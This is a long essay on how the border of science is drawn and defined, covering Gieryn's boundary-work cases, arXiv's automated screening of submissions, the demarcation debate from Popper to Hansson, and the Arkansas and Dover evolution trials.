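John Tyndall, a physicist who succeeded Michael Faraday at the Royal Institution in London, lectured to the public when British scientists had few paid posts. One obstacle he faced was the clergy's great influence over education and over how people explained natural events. Another was that engineers and craftsmen had built steam engines and telegraphs with little apparent help from scientists, so many people saw no reason to pay for research.

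Tyndall's quarrel with the clergy was partly about prayer. When the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid in 1871, clergymen credited the nation's prayers. Tyndall supported a proposal to have the nation pray for the patients of one hospital and compare its death rate before and after, but nobody ran the experiment. In this dispute he described science as useful and empirical, and said religion could offer only emotional comfort. He said scientists cheerfully checked their theories against the facts, while theologians resented any attempt to check theirs.

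Against the engineers, he described science almost the other way round. He now said that scientists went beyond observed facts to the unseen causes behind them. Brewers, for example, had learned from experience how to make good beer but not why their methods worked, so they couldn't explain why a batch went sour. Inventors wanted to make money, while scientists wanted the truth, and research no more needed a practical use than Homer's *Iliad* did. Denying that research had to be useful made sense for a man seeking public money, because William Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, argued that the industrialists who would profit from useful research should pay for it. Oxford and Cambridge, which educated the political elite, were also unlikely to add a subject because it was good for business.

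Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of dishonesty, because science really is both practical and theoretical. Some sociologists had explained ideologies as ways of smoothing over conflicting demands, and others as weapons that a group uses to advance its interests. Gieryn thought both were right. Because of the tensions within science, several descriptions of it are true, and scientists' interests influence which one they present.

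Gieryn called this use of boundary-work expansion, because Tyndall was claiming authority that other groups held. He thinks the campaign helped, noting that by 1914 the government was spending £2 million a year on civil research, or 3.6 percent of civil spending. That was two decades after Tyndall died, and many things besides his lectures could have raised the figure. The evidence that Tyndall changed his description of science to suit his opponent is much stronger, because both versions are in his published writings.

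### The anatomists and the phrenologists

In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, both sides of the dispute over phrenology claimed to be scientists. Phrenologists followed the physician Franz Joseph Gall, who held that each mental faculty has its own organ in the brain and that the organ's size shows the faculty's strength. They claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. George Combe was their leading advocate in the city, and their main opponents were anatomists at its medical school and their allies.

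The two sides disagreed about which questions science could settle. Combe thought phrenology could settle religious and political ones, and phrenologists explained piety by the size of an organ of "veneration". The anatomists, who wanted peace with the Church, suggested that a man on a quasi-religious mission could not judge evidence fairly.

They also disagreed about what counts as a test. Combe said that phrenology rested on experience like any other science. But his critic Francis Jeffrey saw no reason for there to be an organ for the love of children and none for the love of horses, and complained that a theory this loose could escape refutation. The philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum controls sexual activity and is larger in men than in women. He found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, in which the practitioner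 judges size by feel, so Hamilton's exact measurements were irrelevant.

Finally, they disagreed about who should judge. Hamilton challenged Combe to name one practising anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe answered that most of the experts had already shown their contempt for phrenology and so could not be impartial. He told audiences in 1818 to observe nature for themselves, and he compared himself to Galileo, Harvey and Newton, whom the experts of their day had also rejected. Combe was making the resistance argument more than a century before *Structure*, and Kuhn later gave outsiders a theory of why experts resist.

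The anatomists won the dispute. The Edinburgh School of Arts would not let phrenologists use its lecture halls, the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely discussed their work, and Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic. Physiologists meanwhile adopted some of Gall's ideas about the brain but did not accept Combe as a colleague. Gieryn calls this use of boundary-work monopolisation, in which members of a profession keep its authority and resources for themselves by describing rivals as "pseudo" or "amateur".

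### The 1982 report on secrecy

By the late twentieth century American scientists had plenty of public money and wanted to keep control of how they used it. Officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was building weapons with the help of openly published American research. In August 1982 the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at a meeting of optical engineers, which Soviet scientists were attending. A National Academy of Sciences panel, with members from science, industry and government, reported on the problem the following month.

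The panel separated university research from its applications. It argued that universities produce knowledge about nature, not instructions for making equipment, so the Soviet Union had gained little from open publication. Espionage, illegal exports and legal purchases of equipment had helped it far more. The panel concluded that the government should leave nearly all scientific communication unrestricted. It also argued that American technology depended on university research, and noted that federal funding for universities had barely grown in about 15 years.

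The panel separated basic research from technology when it discussed controls but linked them when it discussed funding. Gieryn grants that this is not a contradiction, because basic knowledge can eventually lead to weapons and products. But the vague border helped the panel argue both against controls and for funding. He calls using the border to resist controls the protection of autonomy, in which a profession avoids outside control by blaming outsiders for bad consequences.

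A homeopath who says that ordinary trials do not apply to homeopathy is also protecting autonomy. Unlike the homeopath, the panel supported its request with a claim that others could investigate, namely that the leaks came from elsewhere.

### Trials and maps

In 1985 Gieryn, George Bevins and Stephen Zehr applied the idea of boundary-work to two trials over the teaching of evolution. Tennessee prosecuted the teacher John Scopes in 1925 for breaking its ban on teaching human evolution. Scientists who supported him presented science and religion as different but complementary, so that a Christian could accept both. The Arkansas trial ended in a 1982 ruling against a law requiring schools to teach creation science alongside evolution. There the creationists called themselves scientists, and scientists concentrated on showing that they were not. The scientists' purpose may have shifted from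 winning public respect alongside the churches to expelling a rival from the profession, or they may simply have been answering what their opponents now claimed. It is hard to tell from the comparison which explanation is right.

Gieryn (1998), in *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, compared such descriptions to maps. When a scientific claim reaches a courtroom, boardroom or living room, few people can check the laboratory work. They decide whom to believe partly by using a "cultural map" that places science next to faith, ideology or nonsense, and rival groups offer different maps. His cases include cold fusion, organic farming and two US congressional debates over whether social science belonged with natural science. He found no stable criteria that always separate science from everything else.

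The comparison with maps helps explain why people outside a field find these disputes confusing. A judge who hears two definitions of science can't tell which is better from the definitions alone, but can often check the claims that accompany them, as Hamilton checked Combe's claim about the cerebellum.

### Citing Kuhn as boundary-work

Kuhn is useful to people drawing such maps. Suppose that a creationist group sends this letter to a school board:

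> Thomas Kuhn showed that science advances when a new paradigm replaces a failing one. Most biologists were trained in the old paradigm and will not question it. Our researchers follow the evidence. Please give our theory a place in the classroom.

In the opening sentence, the writers select one characteristic of science, revolution, and omit puzzle-solving. In the next, they call the biologists dogmatic, using them as a foil much as Tyndall used the clergy. They then place their own group inside science. In the last sentence, they ask for a benefit of membership, in this case classroom time.

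A biologist might reply that, according to Kuhn, scientists solve puzzles and creationists have not solved any. This is boundary-work too, because it emphasizes normal science and leaves out revolution. Kuhn's account contains both, just as science for Tyndall was both practical and theoretical, so neither side has to misquote Kuhn. Gieryn defined boundary-work as something scientists do, but Combe did it as fluently as the anatomists, so it is natural to extend the term to outsiders.

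The analysis shows the board that the letter contains no evidence that the old paradigm is failing, though calling the letter boundary-work doesn't refute it.

### A border drawn partly by software

In these cases, scientists drew the border in lectures, reports and testimony, but some of that work now takes place in software. In *Automating the Horae*, Reyes-Galindo (2016) studied arXiv, the website where most physicists, and many mathematicians and computer scientists, post papers before journals review them. He interviewed its founder, the physicist Paul Ginsparg, five of its volunteer moderators, and several people who had had problems with their submissions.

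At that time a core staff of fewer than six handled about 100,000 submissions a year, so software checked each paper before a moderator saw it. One program sorted papers by subject. It ignored common words and worked out which subject's papers were most likely to contain the same mix of technical words, such as "superconductivity" or "black hole". Ginsparg had meant it only to save the moderators work. Occasionally it could not match a paper to any subject, and he was surprised to find that these papers were often fringe science.

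Another program did the reverse and counted only the most common words, such as "the" and "of". People trained in a field use these words in characteristic proportions. Ginsparg reduced the counts to two dimensions and plotted each paper as a point. Physics papers formed one cluster and computer science papers another, while work by untrained authors tended to lie outside both. He called the result, which was almost literally one of Gieryn's maps, "The Holy Grail of Crackpot Filtering".

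Flagged papers went to a moderator, who could accept, reject or move them. Moderators often used a category called general physics for papers that seemed to interest no group of specialists. arXiv does not describe this category as inferior, but physicists know its reputation, and one commenter said it held papers "no serious physicist would read". A physicist whom Reyes-Galindo calls Sisyphus had spent about 35 years applying unusual mathematics to particle theory. After arXiv rejected one of his papers, he published it in a conference volume and resubmitted it. arXiv then accepted it, but under general physics.

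arXiv's moderators rejected just under one percent of physics papers in the year to June 2015, and had instructions to accept a paper when in doubt. Even Phil Gibbs, who founded a rival site for papers that arXiv will not take, said it works well most of the time. The system therefore seems to have made few serious mistakes for its size.

The programs detect whether an author writes like people trained in an existing field and so, in Kuhn's broad sense, belongs to a paradigm. Writing this way is a good sign of competence in normal science, but a paper that mixes two fields' vocabularies could be nonsense or the beginning of a new field, and counting words cannot distinguish them. The programs also learn partly from moderators' earlier decisions, so they may repeat the moderators' mistakes.

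Language models have since made professional prose easy to produce, so an author's style is presumably a much weaker sign of training. The site still puts every paper through "automated and human checks", according to its help page *Submission Status*, but its recent rules rely more on other people vouching for authors. In autumn 2025, it began requiring review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review elsewhere first, The Decoder reported. This may be harder on people trying to found a new field than on those working in an established one, because founders often begin with a position paper.

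Since January 2026, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established author in the same field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Previously, a university email address was enough. In May, the site introduced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-written text they have not checked, such as text that still contains a chatbot's offer to make further changes. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* adds that after the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed outlet must accept each of these authors' papers before they can post it.

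From 1 October, no author may submit more than two new papers in a calendar month or have more than three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026) announced the cap as a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, and wrote that the site had received 40,363 papers in September, about twice as many as two years earlier. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the site's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were sending in many poor papers and delaying everyone else's. The total still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

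Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap limits how much science enters the record to what volunteers have time to check. She is right that a third paper in one month has to wait however good it is, but the cap at least applies equally to professors and amateurs. The endorsement rule formally does too, and it ended an advantage that university staff had enjoyed. In practice, someone in a physics department can ask a colleague to endorse them, while someone working alone may know nobody to ask. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher made a similar complaint and proposed a provisional route, with an internal review, for papers from people in that position. That seems reasonable, though it would take up more of the moderators' time, which is already short.

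### Can the account say who was right?

The obvious complaint about Gieryn's approach is that it describes fair and unfair exclusions in the same way. His treatment of phrenology is an example. He gives three reasons why the anatomists excluded the phrenologists. The anatomists stood to lose reputation and academic territory, Combe's appeal to popular opinion threatened the authority of experts, and phrenology might have turned the Church against science in general. He does not add that the anatomists may have thought phrenology was false, even though he has just described Hamilton's evidence against it. A reader could conclude that the anatomists won because they were better at politics.

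One reply is that Gieryn never meant to judge. He wanted to explain how scientists win authority, just as a historian can explain how a politician won an election without saying who deserved to win. He says that whether the 1982 panel's advice was good for national security is for the public and its legislators to debate. This division of labour is fair and answers most of the complaint. However, he also offers his approach as an escape from "seemingly interminable debates" about whether science is superior to other ways of gaining knowledge. People who have to choose between a vaccine and a homeopathic remedy can't escape that debate, and they can't learn which one works by knowing what each side gains from its description of science.

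Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, accepts that no essential feature separates science from other activities but worries that such a flexible border could cause "dangerous instabilities" in public policy. He describes ways of making it more stable, including organisations that answer to both scientists and politicians. These may help the two groups work together, but they don't guarantee that the border is in the right place.

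A better reply describes the border-drawing and then judges it separately, as Reyes-Galindo does. He explains how the filters work, credits them with spreading research widely, and then criticises them for treating specialists' lack of interest as a lack of quality. He could also point to a paper that arXiv kept out of its theoretical particle physics category until a good journal accepted it. The journal's decision was a check on the moderators by people outside arXiv but still within the profession.

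In Edinburgh, Hamilton's demand that Combe produce a friendly anatomist was a weak argument, because a new theory may have no expert supporters at first. Hamilton's measurements were a strong argument, and Combe's answer that they did not apply left him in roughly the position of Kuhn's astrologer, who could explain his failures but not learn from them. The anatomists had both selfish and good reasons to exclude phrenology. A homeopath or creationist who quotes Gieryn to show that scientists gain from excluding them may therefore be right about the gain, but still has to answer the other reasons for the exclusion.

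## Can science be defined? Laudan and the replies

Gieryn studied how people draw the border of science, but he did not try to say where that border belongs. Philosophers call that question the demarcation problem, and they call a rule that answers it a demarcation criterion. With a good criterion, a school board could ignore the motives of biologists and creationists and check whether each side's work meets it.

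### Popper's criterion

Popper traced his interest in the problem to Vienna in 1919. The psychologist Alfred Adler explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority, and Popper noticed that this theory could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one. In Adler's terms, the first man needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravity, however, implied that starlight passing near the sun would bend by a definite amount. Astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse that year, and a different result could have refuted Einstein.

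Popper held that a statement belongs to empirical science only if it is falsifiable, meaning that it could conflict with some conceivable observation. A falsifiable statement can still be true. "All copper conducts electricity" is falsifiable because a single piece of copper that didn't conduct would contradict it.

But scientists often keep a theory after an observation contradicts it. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. They suspected an unknown planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune's position, proposed another unseen planet. This one did not exist, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the discrepancy. Le Verrier had reasoned the same way both times. His calculations depended on both Newton's laws and a list of known planets, so he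 could tell from a failed prediction that something was wrong, but not what.

Popper's criterion also admits doctrines whose claims are testable but false. In a test Shawn Carlson published in *Nature* in 1985, astrologers tried to pick which of three personality profiles matched a person's birth chart. They expected to be right at least half the time but were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. Their claim was falsifiable, and Carlson's result went against it. According to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several critics have objected that researchers have thoroughly refuted most pseudosciences. Hansson adds that when Popper first named the problem in 1933, he did not mention pseudoscience and wanted to separate empirical science from metaphysics. Falsifiability suits that purpose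 better, because a metaphysical claim may be compatible with anything we could observe.

Popper replied that a doctrine loses its scientific status when its promoters refuse to accept a refutation, and he gave Marxism as an example. This excludes the stubborn astrologer, but it seems to exclude astronomers too, since they kept Newton's theory for half a century after Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit didn't fit it. Lakatos tried to repair the criterion by judging a series of theories over time. A research programme is progressive if its new versions make surprising predictions that observers confirm, such as the existence of Neptune, and degenerating if they only accommodate known facts. This captures the difference between astronomers and astrologers better, but it doesn't specify how long to stay with a degenerating programme.

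### The Arkansas ruling

Falsifiability came before an American court in December 1981, when clergy, parents and teachers challenged Act 590, the Arkansas law on creation science. The philosopher of biology Michael Ruse recalls in *The Arkansas Creationism Trial Forty Years On* (2021) that creationists had studied *Structure* carefully. They argued that evolution and creation science were different paradigms, that people choose between paradigms by commitment rather than evidence, and that schools therefore had no grounds for preferring either one. This is why the plaintiffs called a philosopher, Ruse, as a witness.

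In the McLean v. Arkansas Documentation Project's *Testimony of Dr. Michael Ruse*, Ruse says that scientists explain events by natural laws. If a pitched baseball suddenly dips, for example, a scientist would ask about speed and air resistance rather than suspect divine intervention. He says a scientific theory must also be testable and tentative. Biologists would have to reconsider evolution if they found mammals in extremely old rocks, then none for what they take to be billions of years, then mammals again. By "tentative" Ruse means that scientists must be willing at some point to give up a theory, though they need not constantly question their basic principles. He compares an established theory to a criminal conviction. Strong new evidence would reopen the case, but a mother's deathbed claim that her son was innocent probably would not.

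Judge William Overton struck down the law in January 1982 because it promoted religion. He also held in *McLean v. Arkansas Board of Education* (1982) that creation science was not science, and he drew on Ruse and the other witnesses to list five essential characteristics of science.

1. It is guided by natural law.
2. It explains things by reference to natural law.
3. It is testable against the empirical world.
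4. Its conclusions are tentative.
5. It is falsifiable.

Overton found that the Act's central idea, a sudden creation from nothing, depended on supernatural intervention, so it offered no explanation by natural law and nobody could test or falsify it. The creationist authors also conceded that a flood like the one in Genesis required the supernatural. Their conclusions were not tentative either, because applicants to the Creation Research Society had to affirm that Genesis was "historically and scientifically true". Overton wrote that people may investigate however they like, but they cannot call their method scientific if they begin with the conclusion and refuse to change it.

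The state's lawyer had tried to turn the definition against evolution. The McLean v. Arkansas Documentation Project's transcript of the cross-examination shows him reminding Ruse that creationists considered neither creation nor evolution scientific by Popper's standard. Popper had called Darwinism "a metaphysical research program", though he withdrew part of this criticism in a 1977 lecture and accepted that natural selection is testable. According to the same transcript, when the lawyer asked about *Structure*, Ruse called it a very important book but said that the philosophy of science has no authorities.

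The lawyer did better with the individual claims in the Act. Ruse agreed that scientists could study the earth's geology and age through natural laws, without invoking miracles, but added that creationists often argued instead that the laws had changed or sped up.

### Laudan's objection and Ruse's answer

Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, made much the same point against the ruling itself. His 1982 article "Science at the Bar" argued that the verdict was probably right but Overton had reached it for the wrong reasons. Creationists held that the earth was between 6,000 and 20,000 years old and that a worldwide flood had shaped its rocks. Scientists had tested both claims and found them false. Laudan worried that by calling such claims untestable, the court had protected them from refutation.

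Overton's own opinion supports Laudan here. In it, Overton reports that the astronomer Chandra Wickramasinghe, a witness for the state, testified that "no rational scientist" would believe that the earth was less than a million years old. If evidence can show that a claim is unreasonable, the claim is testable.

Laudan also rejected the requirement about natural law. Newton had good evidence for gravity long before anyone could explain how it worked, and Darwin argued for natural selection without knowing the laws of heredity. On tentativeness, he pointed out that creationists had changed some of their views, and that scientists can be dogmatic too.

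In *Creation-Science is Not Science* (1982), Ruse had called the scientific status of creation science the crux of the case, and he answered Laudan partly by appealing to the law. The US Constitution does not stop a state from teaching bad science, but it does stop a state from promoting religion. A lawyer who showed only that creation science was false would therefore have lost. This explains the plaintiffs' strategy, but it doesn't show that Overton's list is a correct account of science.

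Ruse's better argument, about miracles, was that even if creationists showed that no natural process could have produced living things, they would have shown only that the origin of life has no scientific explanation. One can also defend him by distinguishing a claim from what people do with it. "The earth is ten thousand years old" is testable. But if geologists date a rock at a billion years, a creationist can protect the claim from any such date by answering that radioactive decay used to be much faster. Laudan would say that we should then criticise that answer and ask for evidence that the decay rate changed. He is right that we can do this without deciding whether the creationist is a scientist.

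### The case against looking for a definition

Laudan generalised his objection in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983). He argued that a demarcation criterion must agree with our clear cases, identify a difference that affects how much we should trust a claim, and state conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. If testability is only a necessary condition, we can exclude untestable doctrines but cannot conclude that a testable one is science. If making precise, successful predictions is only a sufficient condition, we can admit astronomy but cannot exclude astrology for lacking them.

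Laudan thought no proposal had met these demands. Aristotle had required certainty and an understanding of causes. In the seventeenth century many scientists gave up the demand for causes, and by the nineteenth century most had accepted that their theories might be wrong. Philosophers then looked for a scientific method but could not agree on one. Laudan thought the sciences were too varied to share a feature that everything else lacks, and called the question "both uninteresting and, judging by its checkered past, intractable". He proposed dropping words like "pseudo-science" and asking of each claim whether the evidence supports it.

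A long record of failure to define science is a good reason for pessimism, but it does not prove that the next attempt will fail. Laudan also demands strict conditions for the definition, which we don't require for most words.

Opponents of evolution welcomed Laudan's conclusion. *The Use and Abuse of Philosophy of Science* (Meyer, 1994) describes the philosopher J. P. Moreland's argument that creationist theories belong in science because they try to solve conceptual problems, which Laudan had considered a main task of scientific theories. *Laudan, demarcation and the vacuity of Intelligent design* (The Panda's Thumb, 2006) reproduces a reply to other such uses of Laudan's work, written by his colleague Brian Leiter. Leiter wrote that the failure of demarcation goes "no distance" towards showing that creationism isn't bad science. He was right, but he exaggerated when he added that every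 major living philosopher of science agreed with Laudan. Hansson, for example, had published a definition of pseudoscience in 1996.

### The revival

In 2013 Pigliucci and the philosopher Maarten Boudry published *Philosophy of Pseudoscience*, a collection of essays by philosophers who mostly thought that Laudan had given up too soon. Pigliucci's essay there relies on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about games. Chess, football and patience share no single feature that makes them games, but they resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do, and we use the word without difficulty. Pigliucci suggested that "science" works the same way. He placed fields on a chart by how much empirical knowledge and how much theoretical understanding they have. Particle physics is high on both, and astrology and intelligent design are low on both. String theory lies in between, with a lot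 of theory and little data.

In Arkansas, Ruse had made a similar point about species. When the state's lawyer objected that dogs and wolves interbreed, Ruse answered that biological concepts are not like triangles, which must have three sides. He could have said the same about science, but that would have made Overton's list much less decisive.

The philosopher Samuel Schindler objects that similarities can't settle whether a field is a science unless we already know which ones matter. Creationists resemble scientists in having journals, research institutes and members with doctorates. A family-resemblance account must explain why these similarities count for less than a record of successful predictions. The natural explanation is that successful predictions give us reason to believe the theory, which is very close to Laudan's view.

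Hansson defines pseudoscience instead of science. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy version of his definition, a claim is pseudoscientific if it conflicts with the most reliable knowledge currently available on its subject and belongs to a doctrine whose leading supporters present it as the most reliable knowledge. A chemistry textbook's mistaken description of DNA meets only the first condition, while a creationist book's correct description of DNA meets only the second. The creationist book's denial that humans and apes share ancestors meets both.

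The condition about doctrine separates pseudoscience from ordinary bad work. A biochemist who runs sloppy experiments on various subjects is a bad scientist. If all her sloppy experiments support one protein theory that her colleagues reject, and she keeps promoting it, Hansson would call her work pseudoscience. He wants to keep the word because pseudoscientists respond to criticism differently from scientists who make mistakes. A palaeontologist who mistakes a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's will probably change her mind when colleagues explain the mistake, while a creationist who thinks humans lived alongside *Tyrannosaurus* will probably avoid the argument.

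Other recent accounts also focus on conduct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* describes two prominent approaches since the 2013 book. One treats pseudoscience as "bullshit", Harry Frankfurt's term for talk by people who don't care whether it is true. The other asks whether people show intellectual virtues. The first approach fits a cynical seller of remedies better than Barry's homeopathic patients, who cared a great deal about what was true.

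Pennock (2009), in *Can't philosophers tell the difference between science and religion?*, answers creationists who cite Laudan to argue that nobody can legitimately distinguish science from religion. He argues that courts and schools need only a "ballpark" demarcation that gets the clear cases right, and that a commitment to natural explanations is enough to separate science from creationism. We can tell day from night without knowing exactly when evening ends. This is a good reply to Laudan's demand for strict conditions, but a rough line is least useful in disputed cases.

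In "Demarcating, Defining and Diagnosing Pseudoscience" (2025), Hansson argues that the word "demarcation" misleads people. Anyone can see which side of a marked border a house is on, so people expect a philosopher's rule to tell them whether a claim is scientific even if they know nothing about the subject. Hansson's definition requires specialists to make that judgment, because they know what the most reliable knowledge is. In practice, he and Laudan would both send the school board to look at the evidence, although Hansson would let it use the word "pseudoscience" afterwards.

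### Parapsychology on a list of seven signs

Many philosophers have offered lists of warning signs instead of a single criterion. One of Hansson's lists, from 1983, has seven signs. Parapsychology is a good test case for it because informed people disagree about the field. A sympathetic reader and a strict one could both apply the list honestly.

| Sign of pseudoscience | Sympathetic reader | Strict reader |
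|---|---|---|
| Belief in authority | Absent: researchers publish their methods | Absent |
| Unrepeatable experiments | Absent: pooled ganzfeld studies often show a small effect | Present: Kekecs's large replication found none |
| Handpicked examples | Absent: the pooled studies include failures | Present: failures that nobody published are missing |
| Unwillingness to test | Absent | Absent |
| Disregard of refuting information | Absent: failed studies lower the reported average | Present: the search continues after some ninety years without a reliable effect |
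| Tests arranged so that they can only confirm | Absent: believers helped to design a test they could fail | Present: some blame failures on sceptics watching |
| Explanations given up without replacement | Absent: an anomaly leaves the rest of physics in place | Present: the effects would contradict physics, and no theory replaces it |

The sympathetic reader finds no signs and the strict reader finds five. They mostly agree about what happened, but they disagree about which people represent the field, how much a failed replication counts, and whether reporting an anomaly means giving up the theory it conflicts with.

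The list also has no threshold for how many signs make a field a pseudoscience. The philosophers Ilmari Hirvonen and Janne Karisto suggest giving each sign a weight and setting a limit on the total. Suppose the limit is half the possible total. With equal weights, the strict reader's five signs out of seven exceed it, so parapsychology is a pseudoscience. But someone who thinks unwillingness to test is four times as serious as any other sign would give it a weight of four, for a possible total of ten. The strict reader's score is then five, which does not exceed the limit. Hansson knows of no principled way to choose the weights.

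The result is much more stable for young-earth creationism. Even a sympathetic reader would have to count the appeal to scripture as belief in authority, and the suggestion that God created starlight already on its way to Earth as a way of avoiding refutation. The list therefore works best on cases that few people need help judging. Its defenders can still say that it gives laypeople useful questions to ask. Asking a parapsychologist "What would change your mind, and have you published your failures?" is more useful than asking "Are you a scientist?"

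### The value of the label to people who cite Kuhn

If Laudan is right, the scientific status that creationists in Arkansas sought had little value. A court could have granted that creation science was a science, and even a paradigm, and still found the evidence overwhelmingly against it. Likewise, if a homeopath showed that homeopathy has a paradigm in Kuhn's broad sense, we would still need to know whether the remedies work.

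Laudan's approach would also help dissidents, because nobody could dismiss them by definition. Robert Gentry, for example, published findings about tiny radioactive haloes in granite that seemed inconsistent with constant rates of decay. Overton wrote that scientists had treated the findings as a minor mystery, and that these had led to no hypothesis that would explain a young earth. On Laudan's view, scientists should answer Gentry's findings on their merits, and until they do, the haloes are slight evidence against a dating method with a great deal of evidence in its favour.

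Those who want to keep the label have to deal with Kuhn's view that discarded theories were once science. In 1987 Dolby reviewed the proposed criteria and concluded that they "do not force a clear decision" about creation science, partly because it resembles orthodox eighteenth-century science. Hansson replies that scientific status depends on the time. Newton's theory of gravity was excellent science in the nineteenth century, but insisting today that it is exactly right would be promoting pseudoscience, because scientists must accept well-founded rejections of older views. This is compatible with Kuhn, who did not suggest returning to discarded theories such as phlogiston.

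Under Hansson's definition, people at the start of a scientific revolution are more at risk of being called pseudoscientists. Copernicus contradicted the best physics of his day, so a strict reader could say his work conflicted with reliable knowledge, which is one of Hansson's conditions. Whether it was pseudoscience would then depend on how he and his followers presented it. A dissident today can avoid the label by offering her theory as a conjecture and saying what would refute it. Creationists who demand equal time in biology lessons claim much more than that.

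## How courts and governments decide what counts as science

Judges must rule on the cases before them even if philosophers leave the definition of science unsettled. In 2005 a federal judge in Pennsylvania heard a case in which Steve Fuller discussed Kuhn's theory of scientific revolutions under oath. Fuller supported a school board that wanted students to hear about intelligent design, but not by endorsing Kuhn.

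### The Dover school board and its critics

In October 2004 the school board of Dover, Pennsylvania, voted six to three to make students aware of problems in Darwin's theory and of other theories, including intelligent design. The following January, administrators read a four-paragraph statement to ninth-grade biology classes because the science teachers had refused to read it. Students heard that Darwin's theory is not a fact, that intelligent design is a different explanation of the origin of life, and that they could consult a book about it, *Of Pandas and People*. The district did not allow students to ask questions about the statement or teachers to discuss it.

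Eleven parents sued, arguing that the policy violated the US Constitution by promoting religion. One of them, Bryan Rehm, had taught science at the high school. According to Education Week (2005), he testified that a board member, Alan Bonsell, had asked the science teachers several times to consider teaching creationism alongside evolution, and that they had refused.

The parents' expert witnesses covered both the biology and the history of the idea. Kenneth Miller, a cell biologist, answered the biochemist Michael Behe's argument that some structures in cells are "irreducibly complex", meaning that they need all their parts to work, so natural selection could not have built them gradually. Miller replied that some parts of Behe's favourite example, the whip-like flagellum that bacteria use to swim, do a different job by themselves. Robert Pennock argued that scientists limit themselves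 to natural explanations because they cannot test supernatural ones.

The philosopher Barbara Forrest compared successive drafts of *Pandas*. The drafts used the word "creation" until 1987, when the Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana law that required schools to teach creation science alongside evolution. Later drafts replaced that word and related terms with "intelligent design" and similar phrases, but kept almost the same definition.

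### Fuller's testimony

Fuller testified on 24 October. In the transcript in the Talk.Origins Archive's *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District*, he calls Kuhn's theory "not only false, but also in a way, bad policy". He thought it fitted only about three hundred years of physics. He called it bad policy because, as he had argued in his books, it leaves no room for rivals while the ruling theory is doing well. That rule would have been awkward for the board, since Fuller did not claim, as Jonathan Wells later did, that Darwinism was in crisis. He listed disputes among biologists, such as whether selection acts on genes, organisms or groups, but said only that these were "rumbling along".

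Fuller relied on Kuhn's description of how a paradigm excludes its rivals. In his view, the theory that combined Darwin's ideas with genetics in the 1930s and 1940s had such a hold on money, journals and jobs that anyone who wanted a fundamental change in biology would need something like a revolution. Some people had argued in court that intelligent design was not science because scientists would have to revolutionise science to accept it. The board's lawyer, Patrick Gillen, asked Fuller whether aiming at a revolution disqualified a theory. Fuller answered, "No, not at all," and gave the example of Lavoisier, who set out to revolutionise chemistry and succeeded.

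Fuller argued that a theory is scientific if people who don't share its author's beliefs can test it. He separated the context of discovery, in which someone thinks of an idea, from the context of justification, in which others test it. Newton's physics grew partly out of his theology, but an atheist can check it. Fuller therefore considered the religious motives of design advocates irrelevant. He also objected to the National Academy of Sciences' definition of a theory as a "well-substantiated explanation", because no new theory could meet it.

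Fuller responded to the claim that evolution is the foundation of biology by arguing that biologists can do most of their work without it. He cited historian Nicolas Rasmussen, who had searched the keywords and abstracts of biology articles from 1989 and found that at most 10 percent mentioned evolution or natural selection. But chemists seldom mention atoms in their abstracts just to say that matter is made of them, so the count cannot show which ideas biologists could do without.

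Fuller supported the board mainly because he thought new theories need recruits. He argued that three or four people cannot develop a theory on their own, especially if the rest of their profession is hostile, and that grant committees favour people who already have a record. He proposed affirmative action for disadvantaged theories, starting in schools. The ACLU of Pennsylvania's *Scientific Revolution 101* (2005), a blog post from the parents' side, joked that there were no black berets in the courtroom but that Fuller was "definitely talking about revolution".

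### The cross-examination

Witold Walczak, a lawyer for the parents, first questioned Fuller about the statement. In a deposition that June, Fuller had agreed that forbidding discussion defeated the purpose of telling students about intelligent design. In court he said the statement was still "better than nothing".

Walczak then tested the argument about recruits by naming several theories that scientists had resisted and later accepted, including plate tectonics, jumping genes, which move around within a genome, and the bacterial cause of ulcers, whose discoverers had just won a Nobel Prize. None of their supporters had needed to start with schoolchildren. According to the Talk.Origins Archive transcript, Fuller replied that in each case some people had academic posts where they could continue the research and train students. He added that design advocates faced ideological hostility.

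He was right that an idea needs people with the time and money to work on it. But a school board cannot create research posts, and fourteen-year-olds who are not allowed to ask questions are unlikely to take up the research. His argument would have been a much better case for a small grant programme for unpopular research.

Fuller made several damaging concessions about intelligent design. He said that evolution was at the moment the better explanation of life, and that he knew of no test that design advocates had carried out. The mathematician William Dembski had proposed a filter for detecting design by ruling out chance and necessity, but as far as Fuller knew, Dembski had not applied it to any living thing. Fuller also agreed that design does not follow from the failings of natural selection. When Walczak suggested that he was telling the court a revolution was needed, Fuller replied,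 "I'm not calling for a revolution at the moment."

The most important exchange was about the rules of science. In the deposition, Fuller had accepted that intelligent design "aspires to change the ground rules of science". He now said he had meant that scientists might make wider use of methods for detecting design, and that the rules of testing would stay the same. But he also agreed that design advocates wanted to go beyond natural causes.

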